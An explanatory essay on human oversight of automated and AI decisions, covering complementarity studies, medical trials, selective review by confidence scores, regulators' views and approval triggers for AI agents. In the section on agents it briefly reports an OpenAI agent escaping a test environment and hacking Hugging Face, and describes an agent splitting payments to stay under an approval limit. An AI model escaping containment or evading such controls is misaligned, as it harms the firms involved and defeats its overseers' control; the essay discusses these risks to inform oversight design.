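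People are not very good at picking which automated recommendations to correct. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited in Lee and colleagues' admissions study, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared members of the public with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI answered 68.9% correctly and a majority vote of the people 49.9%. On 8.9% of questions the people were right and the AI was wrong, so always choosing the correct answer when either side had it would have scored about 78%. The best method tested, which chose between the answers according to how confident each side was, reached 69.3%. The AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence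 was little help in deciding when to ask a person.

Doctors have had the same trouble as members of the public, despite their training. In a 2024 trial that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes, a language model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources. Giving doctors access to the model raised their scores by only two points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

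The gap between the AI alone and doctors using it was smaller in the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. Doctors scored 75% without AI and 82% to 85% with it, while the AI alone scored 87%, according to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. The AI's lead over the doctors using it was not statistically significant. In this trial, involving a doctor lowered accuracy little, but did not clearly raise it.

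Emanuel and colleagues went further in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. According to epocrates, they think AI alone will probably soon provide better care at five basic cognitive tasks than doctors, or than doctors who control an AI. Medical Economics lists information gathering, diagnosis and the choice of tests among the areas where models reportedly already outperform doctors. Much of the evidence for this forecast comes from written or simulated cases, in which someone has already chosen which facts to include.

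### What a weaker judge can add

A reviewer who is less accurate than the system is still useful if they make different mistakes. Berger and colleagues examined more than 41,000 human decisions in ten datasets where the AI was right 77% of the time. When people's first judgment was correct and the AI then gave them wrong advice, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases. The larger problem was that they also tended to keep their own answer when it was wrong, accepting the AI's correct advice in only 34% of cases.

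Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI judge each case independently. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice decides the case. The table applies the paper's average rates to 1,000 cases, and the first person and the AI would disagree on about 340 of them.

| Who settles the disagreement | Correct when the AI was right (210 cases) | Correct when the AI was wrong (130 cases) | Total correct |
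|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | about 71 | about 104 | about 175 |
| Always the AI | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| A second person, working independently | about 149 | about 61 | about 210 |

In this calculation, an independent second person makes the final decisions more accurate than the usual arrangement does, and about as accurate as the AI alone. But the usual arrangement corrects more of the AI's errors (104 against 61). Total accuracy is the right measure if a wrong refusal and a wrong approval are equally bad. If the system's errors are much more serious than the reviewer's, a stubborn reviewer may be preferable despite the lower total accuracy. The proposal also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, and it worked badly where people judged little better than chance.

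In the field studies described earlier, reviewers did well when they had information the system lacked. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. If a person and an AI draw on largely the same information, the person tends to count the same evidence twice, and AI assistance is never the best arrangement. Either the person or the AI should decide alone, depending on how accurate the AI is.

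Research on American judges shows that extra information can improve or worsen their decisions. *Man and machine* describes a study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. A statistical model with additional information predicted those judges' decisions better, which suggests that they were using the information well. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of whether a defendant would cause trouble before trial.

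A loan officer who predicts defaults less accurately than the model can still correct the score of the applicant with the missing card limit, because the card statement shows the limit and the model didn't have it. If the officer only has a bad feeling about an applicant whose file is complete, the model's score is probably more accurate than the officer's judgment.

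## Must a person review every decision?

Reviewers who must check every decision have less time for each, and may catch fewer errors than reviewers who check only the doubtful ones. Regulators and standard-setters disagree about whether a firm may therefore leave some decisions unreviewed. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a decision that nobody checks has no meaningful human involvement, no matter how many others the firm checks. COSO accepts a range of human review for generative AI, from repeating all of its work to sampling exceptions according to risk.

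### One person's decision or the whole process

The ICO is concerned with how a firm made its decision about a particular person, while COSO is concerned with whether a process is reliable. Suppose an insurer's software refuses 2,000 claims a month, and staff re-examine a random 200 and find no mistakes. If the staff can recognise a mistake, probably no more than about 1.5% of the refusals are wrong. That may be good enough for the accounts, which can tolerate small errors. But however accurate the software is, nobody has considered the circumstances of the other 1,800 people.

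The two positions conflict where the law restricts automation itself, but in practice they are often compatible. For example, a British bank may refuse ordinary loans automatically and check only a sample, as long as it provides the safeguards for automated decisions.

The auditor of a British health insurer whose shares are also listed in the United States might accept review of a well-designed sample of claims as a control over the cost of claims. Under UK data protection law, however, the refusals outside the sample are solely automated decisions based on health data. The insurer may make them with the person's explicit consent. Without it, the decision must be necessary for a contract with the person or required or authorised by law, and the insurer must also meet a substantial public interest condition.

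An insurer that meets none of these conditions must have a person review every refusal before it takes effect. If it has too few reviewers, they will hurry, and a hurried review may not count as meaningful. Hurrying through every refusal may also catch fewer errors than carefully reviewing selected claims. The insurer has to hire more reviewers or find a legal basis for automating the refusals, because even a better sample would leave some refusals unreviewed.

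The ICO warns that similar decisions can matter a great deal to some people and little to others, as when a bank's fraud software freezes an account. Unless a firm is confident that it can tell these people apart, it should apply its safeguards to everyone.

### The case for reviewing each decision

The best argument for reviewing each case is that the bank's low average error rate does not help the applicant with the missing card limit. That applicant has a claim to a correct decision, and perhaps to a hearing, and the bank cannot satisfy that claim by treating other applicants well. The Medicare Advantage rule and California's SB 1120 reflect this view, but only for denials on medical grounds.

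The argument is weaker if the review is a formality. An officer's 15-second look at an applicant's file may legally count as a review, but it hardly gives the applicant a hearing.

### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

Many systems produce a confidence score with each output, and a firm can use the score to decide which cases a person reviews. In one of COSO's examples, an AI agent that reconciles accounts posts an entry automatically only if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. All other entries go to a queue, with enough context for a person to review them. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff then sample the results to confirm that they are still accurate.

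An invented example shows why this can work better than reviewing everything. A system produces 10,000 outputs. It assigns high confidence to 9,000 of them, which contain 18 errors, and low confidence to the other 1,000, which contain 80. The firm has 500 hours for review, so reviewers can spend 30 minutes on each low-confidence output or three minutes on every output. Assume they detect and correct 60% of errors in the longer reviews and 40% in the shorter ones.

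| | Review only uncertain outputs | Review all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 40% |
| Errors corrected | 48 | about 39 |
| Errors left | 50 | about 59 |

Selective review leaves fewer errors even though it misses all 18 errors in the confident group. If reviewers of all 10,000 outputs detected about 49% of the 98 errors, they would correct 48, the same number as selective review. Above that rate, reviewing everything leaves fewer errors.

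Reviewers also wrongly change some correct outputs. If they do this to 1% of the correct outputs they see, the selective review adds about 9 errors and the full review about 99. The full review would then leave about 158 errors in total, more than the 98 the system made on its own, and the selective review would leave about 59.

This depends on the system being less confident when it is wrong. If the 98 errors were spread evenly across all decisions, the uncertain group would contain only about ten of them, and selective review would leave about 92 uncorrected. The small OpenAI model in Xu and colleagues' experiment was about as confident when wrong as when right, so a firm can't assume its own system meets this condition.

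The bank in the loan example routes cases similarly, sending only scores near the cut-off to an officer. This works for applicants whose risk is borderline, but not for errors in the data, because the more a missing card limit lowers someone's score, the less likely an officer is to see the file.

The firm can also check a random sample of the confident outputs. A 5% sample, or 450 outputs, would correct hardly any of the 18 errors in that group and has about a 40% chance of containing none of them, but it can alert the firm if errors become much more common. If a software update raised the number of errors from 18 to 180, the sample would contain about nine.

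### Making someone answerable for the process

Some officials think regulators have relied too much on individual reviews. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers on June 30, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that having a human in the loop for everything an AI agent does was "unlikely to be realistic". She added that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw a possible shift in the approach of the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

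Breeden was talking about agents that trade and make payments. She did not suggest that banks could stop reviewing loan refusals, or say what the new frameworks should contain. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on Risk.net, goes further, reporting that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, think reviewing individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process.

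Financial firms have made similar arguments. At three roundtables the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do (Bank of England, 2026). They also thought it was no longer tenable to insist on understanding a model's inner workings. These firms would save money if supervisors expected fewer individual reviews, but their arguments may still be sound.

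COSO wants each generative AI tool to have a named owner who has the authority to make changes and is accountable for the results. Lawyers writing on Mondaq say that in British finance, the public and regulators will hold the relevant senior managers responsible for the AI their firms use. But they add that knowledge of an AI system is usually spread across technology, compliance and other departments, so the accountable executive may know little about how it fails.

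*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, gives a reason to prefer an executive to a nominal reviewer. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system tends to absorb the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they shield the system and its makers from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the driver in a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame even though a control-room light had led them to think that a stuck-open valve was closed.

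A loan officer who has 15 seconds to review each refusal is in a similar position. The officer's name is on the file, but other people chose the model, the screen and the workload. An executive who made those choices can more fairly be held responsible, and can also fix the cause. But holding the executive responsible later doesn't help an applicant who needs the loan now.

### Green's proposal

Green argued in a 2021 paper that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms as policies require. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only if it won approval.

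In the example of the 10,000 outputs, an agency would have to measure the two detection rates before choosing between the forms of review. If tests showed that reviewers found almost no errors, it would have to redesign the process or not use the algorithm.

Green's proposal has practical difficulties. Tests before launch show little about how reviewers will behave after a year of routine use, and a vendor may update the model, so the agency would have to repeat the tests, which takes time and money. Public approval also suits a welfare office better than a private bank, although a banking supervisor could examine the bank's evidence instead.

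### What AI agents change

An AI agent takes a series of actions to reach a goal. An agent that processes a loan application might fetch the credit report, read bank statements, email the applicant for a missing document and update the bank's records. If this takes 200 actions and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, the approvals take 100 minutes, which is probably enough time for an officer to process the application without the agent.

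Checking only the result is risky because the reviewer can miss errors made along the way. If a task takes about 200 actions, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of going wrong, about 18% of such tasks will contain at least one error. An agent that opens the file of another customer with the same name may write a coherent summary of the wrong person's finances, so the officer who reads the summary needs to see which file it came from.

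Firms therefore need to choose when an agent must stop and get a person's approval. FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft published in June, suggests requiring approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original task. A firm could also require one or two people to authorise payments above a certain value, or keep agents out of payment systems so that a person must execute each transaction. The draft recommends recording the agent's key intermediate steps and investigating reviewers who always approve what the agent proposes.

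The FSB strengthened this advice in the final version. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the guidance of October 15 says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval. The FSB also removed a recommendation to treat agents as "synthetic employees", warning that they "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. Managers should not expect an agent to ask before doing something unusual, as they might expect an experienced employee to. The guidance is not binding, and FINRA's suggestions on agents are similarly tentative.

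An agent that needs approval for payments over £1,000 can still make ten payments of £900 without it, so the firm also needs a limit on the total. The agent must be unable to bypass either control. Reuters mentions a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. A limit that the payment system enforces is safer than one that appears only in the agent's instructions.

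Stopping an agent can also do damage. The Bank of England's February *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion among members from finance, technology firms and universities. Some worried that shutting a system down with a kill switch could also block payments across the financial system. One member thought errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor a system's individual components in real time, which probably means using software.

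### Models that check other models

COSO lists comparing the outputs of independent models as one of its control methods. The FSB's draft describes "AI-in-the-loop", in which AI monitors a system and alerts people, who decide how to respond. The FSB expects firms to need this as they use AI for more purposes.

A checking model could improve the selective review in the earlier example. If it examined the 9,000 confident outputs and flagged 70% of the errors and 2% of the correct outputs, reviewers would get about 190 more cases, including about 13 of the 18 errors. If they still caught 60% of the errors in the cases they reviewed, they would correct about eight more, leaving about 42 errors instead of 50.

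The checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. If a credit report is missing a card's limit and both models treat the card as nearly maxed out, they will agree, and the officer will never see the file. A simple rule that flags every blank field would catch this error more reliably than a second complex model.

A model that checks another model's decisions cannot meet a legal requirement for human review, however accurate it is. If both models reject a loan application and no officer considers it, the refusal is still solely automated under UK and EU data protection law. The engineer who built the checking model doesn't count as a reviewer, and presumably neither does an executive who approved the confidence threshold. The checking model also cannot replace either of the two people who must confirm a biometric match under the EU AI Act, or the licensed clinician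 who must review a medical denial in California.
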